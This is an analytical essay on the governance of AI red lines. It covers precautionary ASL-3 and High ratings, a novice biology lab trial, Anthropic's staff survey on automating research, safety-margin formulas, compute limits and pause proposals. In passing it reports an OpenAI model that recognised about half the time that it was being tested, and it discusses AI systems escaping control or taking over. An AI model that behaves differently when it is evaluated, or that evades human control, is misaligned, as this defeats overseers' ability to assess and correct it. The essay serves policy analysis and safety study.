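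AISI's estimate of the lag, counted from July, implies that open-weight models will match Sol's hacking ability between November 2026 and February 2027. In October, 73% of the PHP installations on the internet ran versions that no longer receive fixes.

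## When nobody can say whether a line has been crossed

Measuring warning time or detection delay requires at least a rough date for the crossing. In hacking, testers could place most crossings within a few months, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Biology and AI research have no check this simple. Several times since 2025, developers applying thresholds in these fields could not say whether a new model had crossed them.

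### Ratings given as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its earlier models had ASL-2 protections, mainly defences against opportunistic theft of the weights and training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 is supposed to hold off sophisticated non-state attackers. It added more than 100 security controls and classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

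Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy called for stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model did not need them but warned that the next one might, and it wanted to develop and test the protections before they became necessary. It could still remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

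OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run commands. The company treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not say for sure whether it could, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. In August, OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in almost the same words.

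This is a sensible way to manage risk. If the model turns out to be harmless, the main downsides are the work of building the protections and some legitimate questions that the classifiers block. Under a ban, the same doubt would have much larger consequences. If a regulator had treated failure to rule out the ability as a crossing, it would have kept all three products off the market on evidence that their own developers considered inconclusive, while waiting for proof would have let all three through.

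The ratings can't be used to date a crossing either. A precautionary rating records when a company stopped being confident that its models were below the line. The crossing may have come later, with a stronger model, or earlier, with one that the company had wrongly cleared.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on the 2025 ratings comes from a randomised trial held in the summer of that year. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a real laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included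 irrelevant ones. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished, against five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, although they put the probability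 of a benefit at about 85%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

This is close to a direct test of OpenAI's High level, but it doesn't settle whether 2025 models had reached it. A larger trial could narrow the range, but even if it found an effect of exactly 1.4, somebody would still have to decide whether that was "meaningful", because OpenAI's definition gives no number.

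Models of that period already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. This is compatible with the trial's results, because someone taking a test is given a well-formed question and has the answer marked, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong fragments and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

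A model can also outscore experts on a test and still get more than half of the questions wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a virology test on which experts average 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. An expert might spot many of the model's mistakes, but a novice would have little chance.

The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began and in the same month as Opus 4.6. They suggest that the 2025 ratings were cautious, but they are weak evidence about later models or more practised users. A trial this slow also gives little warning, since open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in hacking in less time than the trial took to produce results.

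### The next biological threshold

By February 2026, Anthropic was trying to rule out a higher threshold, CBRN-4, partly through trials with experts. In one trial, people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted its critical failures. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of increasing ability. It lowered that cutoff to 1.8 after consulting experts and concluding that the new figure better represented the obstacles to carrying out a written protocol in a laboratory.

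The new threshold made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users made too many mistakes to meet either figure. But a model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the old signal and would not come close to triggering the new one. The change may still be right, since the novice trial also suggests that good written advice does not reliably lead to success in the lab.

The trial is also a poor guide to how fast models are approaching either figure. Participants averaged 8.4 critical failures with Opus 4 and two days to work, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and four days, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and three days. Failures fell as the time allowed rose, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the models.

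Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but found the case less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about who might attempt such an attack and what help they would need. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used a threshold called CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

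### Sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No test measures this directly, so Anthropic built proxy tests on which a low score would show that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them for the results to show that it was below the threshold.

| Proxy test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
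|---|---|---|
| Making low-level machine-learning code run faster | 100 times | Best result 190 times, or 427 times with an experimental scaffold |
| Making the training of a small language model run faster | 4 times | 34 times |
| Small research projects, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

The scores did not neatly match the milestones' order of difficulty. On an easier milestone, repairing real software, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 of 45 problems, just short of the required half.

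Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then went back to the other five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

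*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, examines the case that Anthropic built on this survey. It points out that one of the five never directly answered the question, so a more accurate result would be 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50%. The unanimous result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 people saw a 45% chance or thought it impossible.

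The amount of bias from questioning only the staff on one side depends on why they changed their answers. If they had imagined an easier threshold than the real one, there was less need to check the other eleven for the same mistake, because anyone who said "unlikely" about an easier threshold would presumably say the same about the real one. But if some people changed their minds because they thought harder, a few of the eleven might have moved the other way if asked to think again. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to believe that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it warned that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

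METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR based its conclusion on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. By the time METR sent its review on 27 April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

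METR also doubted that the threshold was in the right place. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously before anyone had fully automated a researcher's job, so the speedup could become dangerous while the model was still below the threshold.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

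The verdict had little practical effect. If Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. It prepared a similar report anyway because it considered itself to be in a "gray zone". Under a ban, whether Anthropic could release the model would have depended on the survey.

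Anthropic assessed two later models by comparing them with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, ranks it no higher overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are easier than absolute judgements, but if nobody can be sure that Fable 5 is below a line, nobody can be sure that an equally capable model is below it either.

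### Arguing about definitions while models improve

Some critics argue from cases like these that proposals for red lines wrongly assume everybody will notice when a dangerous ability appears and something will change. In practice, they say, the ability arrives in a product and is in wide use by the time people finish arguing about whether it counts. Claims about self-replicating systems led to this kind of dispute. Some early proposals would have forbidden AI systems to act online by themselves, but companies now sell agents that do so, and the argument has shifted to permissions and monitoring. These critics think drawing more lines may do harm, because each one that developers ignore makes the next easier to ignore.

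Defenders of red lines blame weak enforcement. They note that laws against murder don't prevent every murder, but this is no reason to repeal them. Some add that a red line should govern what developers do, such as which tests they run before a release, because outsiders can check this even when a model's abilities are in doubt.

The defenders have a good case on online agents, because companies knew what they were releasing and no authority stopped them. That was a failure to act (premise 5). Their case is weaker on biology, where even a regulator with unlimited powers would have had to guess whether ChatGPT agent had reached the High level. That is a failure of premise 1, that someone can define the line in terms a test can check.

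Still, the comparison with criminal law helps the defenders more than it seems to. Courts can apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" because a judge who is not a party to the case can settle doubtful cases. At Anthropic, an internal team criticises the evidence, and then the chief executive and another company officer decide. A vague line is much more dangerous when the people interpreting it also want to release the model.

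Under commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Anthropic, one of the 16, concedes that parts of CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 involve fundamental uncertainty or need better forms of measurement. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, with safety margins wide enough to allow for uncertainty.

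For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from universities and leading companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to address it. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, which is broader than a ban.

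Even supporters saw problems. One participant observed that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. Anthropic's tests illustrate this. Anyone can check whether a model makes code run 100 times faster, and Opus 4.6 did, but that doesn't show that it could replace a researcher. That question is much closer to the worry behind the line, and Anthropic had to ask its staff to answer it.

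Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, since even ordinary programming tools help improve software. They also worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Regular reports would make it easier to work out when a line was crossed, though they would not prevent the crossing. They would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, which a ban on release would not cover.

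The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews took place months before the Opus 4.6 survey, so the participants were not reacting to that dispute.

### A rewritten policy

A new version of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, about three weeks after the company released Opus 4.6. The old version had committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and expects to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, doubt about whether a line has been crossed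 has a milder consequence than a pause. According to METR's summary of the first report, Anthropic will have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 is unable to automate research.

Anthropic moved in this direction partly to avoid slowing down, as Semafor's headline indicates. A pause does little good if an equally capable rival carries on. Anthropic had also found the old thresholds hard to apply. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability.

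Moving a line counts as a failure of the strategy if it lets a developer go ahead where the old rule would have stopped it. The rewrite did not do this for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had judged the model to be below both thresholds, and even crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only the report and security already described. But the rewrite did weaken the commitment to stop at some later crossing. An if-then commitment can still be useful after such a change, because the developer must still provide protections and reports, but a ban requires little once stopping is optional.

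Precautionary ratings make this standard harder to apply. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one participant asked how treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from saying that it had, and whether the distinction meant Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment, which it had since changed. If a promise takes effect only when a model definitely crosses a line, a company can protect the model as though it had crossed the line without ever having to keep the promise.

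The exception for competitors is also weak because, if three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause. Rivals can catch up quickly, as OpenAI did in hacking ability within about a month of the Mythos Preview announcement.

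## How each sign would change the design of a ban

If systems cross a red line too quickly, the ban has to apply earlier or its enforcers have to act faster. If an ability turns up in models that are already in use, somebody has to re-examine those models and plan for the copies that nobody can withdraw. Neither change does much for the other problem, because an earlier line for new models leaves the old ones running, and even a thorough search of old models gives little warning of what the next one will do.

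### How wide a safety margin has to be

A safety margin has to cover growth in ability between tests, further growth while people respond, and any ability the tests miss. Suppose ability doubles every D months, testers examine the best model every T months, and developers or governments need R months to act on a warning. Suppose also that a model's true ability is G times what the tests show, where G is the elicitation gap.

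In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level and nobody reacts. Its true ability is already G times the warning level. By the next test, T months later, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D), and by the end of the response it has grown by a further 2^(R/D). If it is still to be below the red line at that point, the margin between the warning level and the line must be at least

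margin = G × 2^((T + R)/D)

As an illustration, if ability doubles every 4 months, tests run every 3 months, a response takes 6 months, and models can do twice what tests show, the growth factor over those 9 months is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. Doubling that to cover the gap between tests and real ability gives a margin of about 9.5. If the danger begins with models that can do 40 hours of an expert's work, the warning level has to be about 4.2 hours. A model that tests just below that level can really do 8.4 hours of work. Three months later, the best model can do 14 hours, and the next test gives the warning. Six months after that, models reach 40 hours.

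The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Margin | Warning level for a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.2 hours |
| Tests every month | 6.7 | 5.9 hours |
| Response within a week | 3.5 | 11.4 hours |
| Response in 9 months | 16 | 2.5 hours |
| Sevenfold elicitation gap | 33 | 1.2 hours |
| Ability doubles every 8 months | 4.4 | 9.2 hours |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 45 | 53 minutes |

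Saving a month in testing helps as much as saving a month in the response, but the response usually has more months to save. The time it takes to run the test also counts. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory took almost eight months to produce results, and adding eight months to the example would raise the margin to 38.

The pace of progress matters most because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano described data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. If the pace doubled just after a regulator had set the margin at 9.5, the margin would last 4.5 months instead of nine. Waiting for the next test could take three of those months, leaving six weeks for a response that needs six months.

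The formula assumes that ability lies on a single scale on which "twice as much" means something. Task length comes close, since eight hours is twice four, but eight hours' work against a weak network is not equivalent to eight hours' work against a hardened one. Success rates fit the formula less well. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours, on which AI systems did acceptable work less than 2% of the time a year earlier and about 40% of the time by November. That is at least a twentyfold rise, and it can't happen again because the maximum is 100%. Completed attacks on AISI's 32-step network went from none to three in ten, which can't be expressed as a multiple because the starting figure is zero. The biology thresholds depend on whether help is "meaningful", which has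 no unit to multiply.

The elicitation gap may not be constant, since tests with small token budgets underestimate a model's ability more on long tasks than on short ones. A margin also does not protect against a jump larger than the margin. The formula is most useful for checking whether a proposed rule is roughly consistent. For example, a government that needs nine months to act and sets its warning at half the dangerous level would not have enough time under any plausible values for the formula's inputs.

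### Warning lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "Yellow Line" below each red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests, and models above it would need stricter assurance. The paper doesn't say where to put the yellow line. The margin formula is an attempt to work that out.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies a similar idea to an imagined government project to build highly capable AI. Technical staff would have to report certain abilities to the project's leaders well before those abilities reached the level that triggers a pause. Tests would take place at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown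 by a set factor. In the company frameworks Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed, that factor was two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind.

If the testing interval is stated as a growth factor, that factor replaces 2^(T/D) in the formula. If effective compute doubles every four months and is a fair measure of ability, testing at every fourfold increase gives a margin of 4 × 2.8 × 2, or about 23. That is much wider than the margin for quarterly tests, but the factor of 4 stays correct if progress speeds up, because the tests then come sooner. However, nobody knows how much a new training method has raised effective compute until they have tested a model trained with it. Setting both a time interval and a growth interval, and testing at whichever comes first, is safer.

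Governments can also respond faster. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a warning system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Delivering a message is easier than deciding what to do, which would take up most of a six-month response. Her other proposals address that decision. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project could pass certain checkpoints only with an affirmative safety case, meaning a positive argument that it is safe to continue.

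Requiring a safety case would change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because it recognised around half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. Under such a rule, the testers' uncertainty would probably have delayed the release.

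The usual objection to drawing red lines early is that they forbid harmless systems. In 2019, OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but a ban on anything much stronger than GPT-2 would have stopped GPT-3, which did no harm on the scale that red lines are meant to prevent. With a margin of 9.5, a regulator who halts development at the warning level stops it nine months before the danger if the tests miss half of a model's ability, and 13 months before if they miss nothing.

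The formula doesn't require a halt at that point, because it allows ability to keep growing throughout the response. A warning line can therefore trigger preparations for a halt, such as tighter security, a drafted order and more frequent tests, without forbidding anything. This answers the objection only if the preparations finish in time, which OpenAI's did not after its first High rating for hacking. A regulator with good reason to expect such delays would have to impose the halt earlier, which would forbid some harmless systems.

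### Limits on computing power

Sudden jumps in ability matter less if a rule limits the computation used in training instead of measured ability. A company can be surprised by what its model can do, but is unlikely to be surprised by how much computation the training used. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. A ban would prohibit runs above that threshold rather than only require companies to report them.

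Other proposals limit the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises an American bill that would prohibit building new AI data centres. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, since a large data centre is hard to hide, but the ban would be slow to take effect because companies could keep training models in existing centres. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research into building limits into chips, which would reach those centres as companies replaced their hardware.

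A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After two years, a company that obeys a ceiling of 10^26 operations could build a system that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when the ceiling was set. To hold ability steady, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.25 × 10^25, and by then many more organisations could afford to reach it. The regulator would also need tests of ability to know when to lower the ceiling, so a compute limit mostly postpones the problem of measuring ability.

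A ceiling on training also doesn't cover anything done afterwards, such as adding better scaffolds or larger token budgets. And it applies equally to a dangerous model and an equally large one for translating documents. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a forum post, calls compute caps "blunt proxies" and predicts that companies' lawyers will find ways to comply on paper while building what the cap was meant to prevent. The post compares this to tax avoidance, where a firm might escape 80% of what the law intended without breaking it.

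Still, compute limits and ability limits fail in different circumstances, which is an argument for having both. Compute limits give some protection against a jump in ability that no test predicted, as long as the jump came from scale, and ability tests do the same for small models that are dangerous.

### Banning what comes before the danger

The lawyer's post proposes banning precursors. A law against "whatever could lead to human extinction" can't be enforced, because nobody can prove a breach until it is too late. The post cites nuclear agreements, which set limits on things inspectors can measure: nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Its examples of precursors for AI are autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception.

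The nuclear figures support the idea less directly than the post implies. The plutonium and uranium quantities come from rules on how much missing material international inspectors must be able to detect, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. Neither is itself a ban. More importantly, any fixed amount of computation will produce more ability each year, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

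In September 2026, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, proposed a ban that includes precursors. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous abilities, such as developing biochemical weapons and "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

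The last precursor, automated research, is worth singling out because it shortens every safety margin. Limiting it would protect the warning time for all the other red lines. By the formula, keeping the doubling time at four months instead of letting it fall to two helps more than any improvement in testing.

Precursor abilities are no easier to measure than the dangerous abilities they lead to. Anthropic had to rely on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether a model had crossed its threshold for automating research. When a ban on self-replication began, anyone could already use open-weight models for part of the task. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, as Christiano suspects, a ban on AI developing AI would come after much of the change it was meant to prevent. Precursor bans work best for abilities that are easy to test and that no existing model has, but few candidates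 meet both conditions.

### Going back over released models

A pause on new models does nothing about latent capabilities in existing ones. Rodriguez reassures listeners that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before. That is an advantage of a slowdown, but it also means that any dangerous ability already in those models would remain available, so somebody has to test them for it.

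The obvious fix is to retest released models whenever elicitation improves. Suitable triggers include a much better scaffold, a new fine-tuning method, or a large fall in the price of running a model. Retesting every model would be expensive, but testers can start with the middle model and halve the range after each result. If a developer has released seven models and each is at least as able as the one before, three tests are enough to find the first that succeeds. A later model is sometimes less able, as Fort's results with small models showed, so testers should also test at least a sample of the models they skipped.

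Retesting also corrects the safety margin for future models. Suppose a regulator has assumed a twofold elicitation gap, and retesting with a new scaffold shows that released models can do five times what the original tests suggested. The margin rises from 9.5 to about 24, and the warning level for a 40-hour line falls from 4.2 hours to 1.7. The best current model may already be above that level.

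The law has to cover abilities that a model does not yet show. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence fits these latent abilities well because it includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. "Easily" would need a numerical limit, perhaps on the cost of the modification as a share of the original training cost. The agency they propose would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. By contrast, the lawyer's post notes that the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of certain systems but lets a company go on developing them internally.

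The post also argues for strict liability, under which a company is responsible for a forbidden ability even if it didn't intend it. European product law already holds manufacturers liable for defective goods, however careful they were. Strict liability would also help uncover latent capabilities. If developers were liable only for abilities they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for others. Making them liable for whatever others later find in their models would give them a strong reason to search hard before release.

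When a retest finds a banned capability, a regulator needs the power to act against hosted models quickly and proportionately. It might start with milder restrictions and order a full withdrawal only if those failed. Businesses build products on particular models, so withdrawal would be less disruptive if providers had to keep an older, safer version ready. Without such a fallback, a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on.

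### Before anyone publishes the weights

Developers can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models they have to take precautions before release. A version of the margin formula shows how much stricter those precautions need to be. The model no longer grows, but elicitation keeps improving for as long as people use it. Suppose the gap is twofold on the day of release and better scaffolds and tools add a factor of 1.5 each year. A hosted model that testers re-examine every year needs a margin of 2 × 1.5, or 3, if the provider can withdraw it promptly. A published model that people will use for four years needs 2 × 1.5^4, or about 10. With a 40-hour red line, a developer could host a model that reached 13 hours in tests, but could publish one only if it reached no more than four hours.

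A regulator could also require a developer to host a model for several months before publishing its weights, so that outsiders could look for latent capabilities while the developer could still withdraw it. That would delay research that depends on open models, including the kind of outside testing that has exposed latent capabilities.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help with biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biological-threat text, the filtered models resisted for up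 to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

This is a much better result than refusal training gives, because the ability is absent instead of hidden. But an attacker with enough of the right text would not need much computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. The main protection is that the text is hard to collect, which is a serious obstacle for an amateur and a smaller one for a government laboratory.

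The filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them, for example through a search tool. So filtering protects best when the danger comes from facts that are hard to find. It would do little about hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a developer can't remove code from the training data without ruining the model for most of its customers. Larger models might also work out some of the missing facts themselves.

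### From prohibition to defence

Once an ability is widespread, there is a strong case for spending less effort on forbidding it and more on adapting to it. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few leading developers have it. The cost of matching them then falls until almost anyone can afford to. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to prepare. To stop the spread altogether, they would have to police ever smaller amounts of computing power, which would increasingly restrict everyone's freedom.

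On this view, the first crossing still matters a great deal, because it begins the buffer period before open-weight models catch up. In hacking, their lag puts that buffer at roughly four to seven months. If a capability is latent, the buffer runs down before anyone knows it has begun, so a government has a reason to keep paying for careful tests even if it has given up on a ban.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparations into those that make harmful use less likely, those that stop harmful use from doing its initial damage, and those that limit the consequences afterwards. Against hacking, a government could require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, help software makers fix flaws, and make sure that hospitals can restore their systems from backups. Against biological threats, it could screen orders for synthetic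 DNA, improve ventilation in public buildings, and stockpile protective equipment. Unlike a ban, most of these measures would be worth having even if the danger from AI turned out to be smaller than expected.

Defence may be slower than attack. Anthropic allows up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, which is about two weeks longer than a four-month buffer. Even after a repair exists, people have to install it, and many copies of PHP are still outdated. Vaccines and ventilation take years. Defenders have some advantages, including earlier access to the best models and the right to inspect their own systems, but a town's water company may be unable to use either.

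Some dangers may have no adequate defence, however quickly people try to build one. A ban is the only option against those dangers, and it would no longer be available if the latent capability were already widespread. Defence also works mainly against misuse by people. It offers much less protection against AI systems that escape human control, because they might attack the defences themselves.

### Slowing down now

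Slower progress would make every repair for unwarned crossings easier. If ability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the margin in the example would shrink from 9.5 to 4.4, and a regulator could let developers get more than twice as close to the danger before warning them. Early lines would therefore catch fewer harmless systems, though the slowdown would also delay other harmless systems.

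In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. Patel (2026), summarising his podcast interview with Christiano in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Such a pause would cover algorithmic progress, which a limit on computing power leaves out.

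The argument rests largely on the risk of theft. If a company stops work on a system it recognises as dangerous and a rival government then steals the weights, the company can no longer safely stop. It can therefore respond to a warning only if its security is already strong enough to prevent the theft. Christiano thinks that security at the leading companies is not strong enough, and that their risk assessment might not notice when things start to go wrong. The blogger thezvi agrees about theft but thinks it is impossible to keep a state from stealing a model that runs in the data centres of several cloud companies. If so, a pause that lasts until weights are secure might never end for widely deployed models.

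Christiano's urgency comes from his estimates. He told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the chance of AI taking over in that time is closer to 10% than to 1%. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, although the two figures may not describe the same event. He calls any such number a subjective opinion. Part of what changed his mind was evidence on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Three METR researchers spent weeks examining the company's private data and reached a similar conclusion, but they could not publish the data, so outsiders have to take an important part of the case on trust.

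Others who take the danger seriously are less sure about when to pause. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that comes before most people see the need for it may collapse, and may be harder to repeat. But waiting for clearer evidence is safe only if the evidence comes in time, and an unwarned crossing is one where it doesn't. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

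Companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily. Rodriguez points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers. The bill by Sanders and Casar would remove that pressure within the United States by making the pause compulsory, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. It would also make it American policy to seek similar limits abroad. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.
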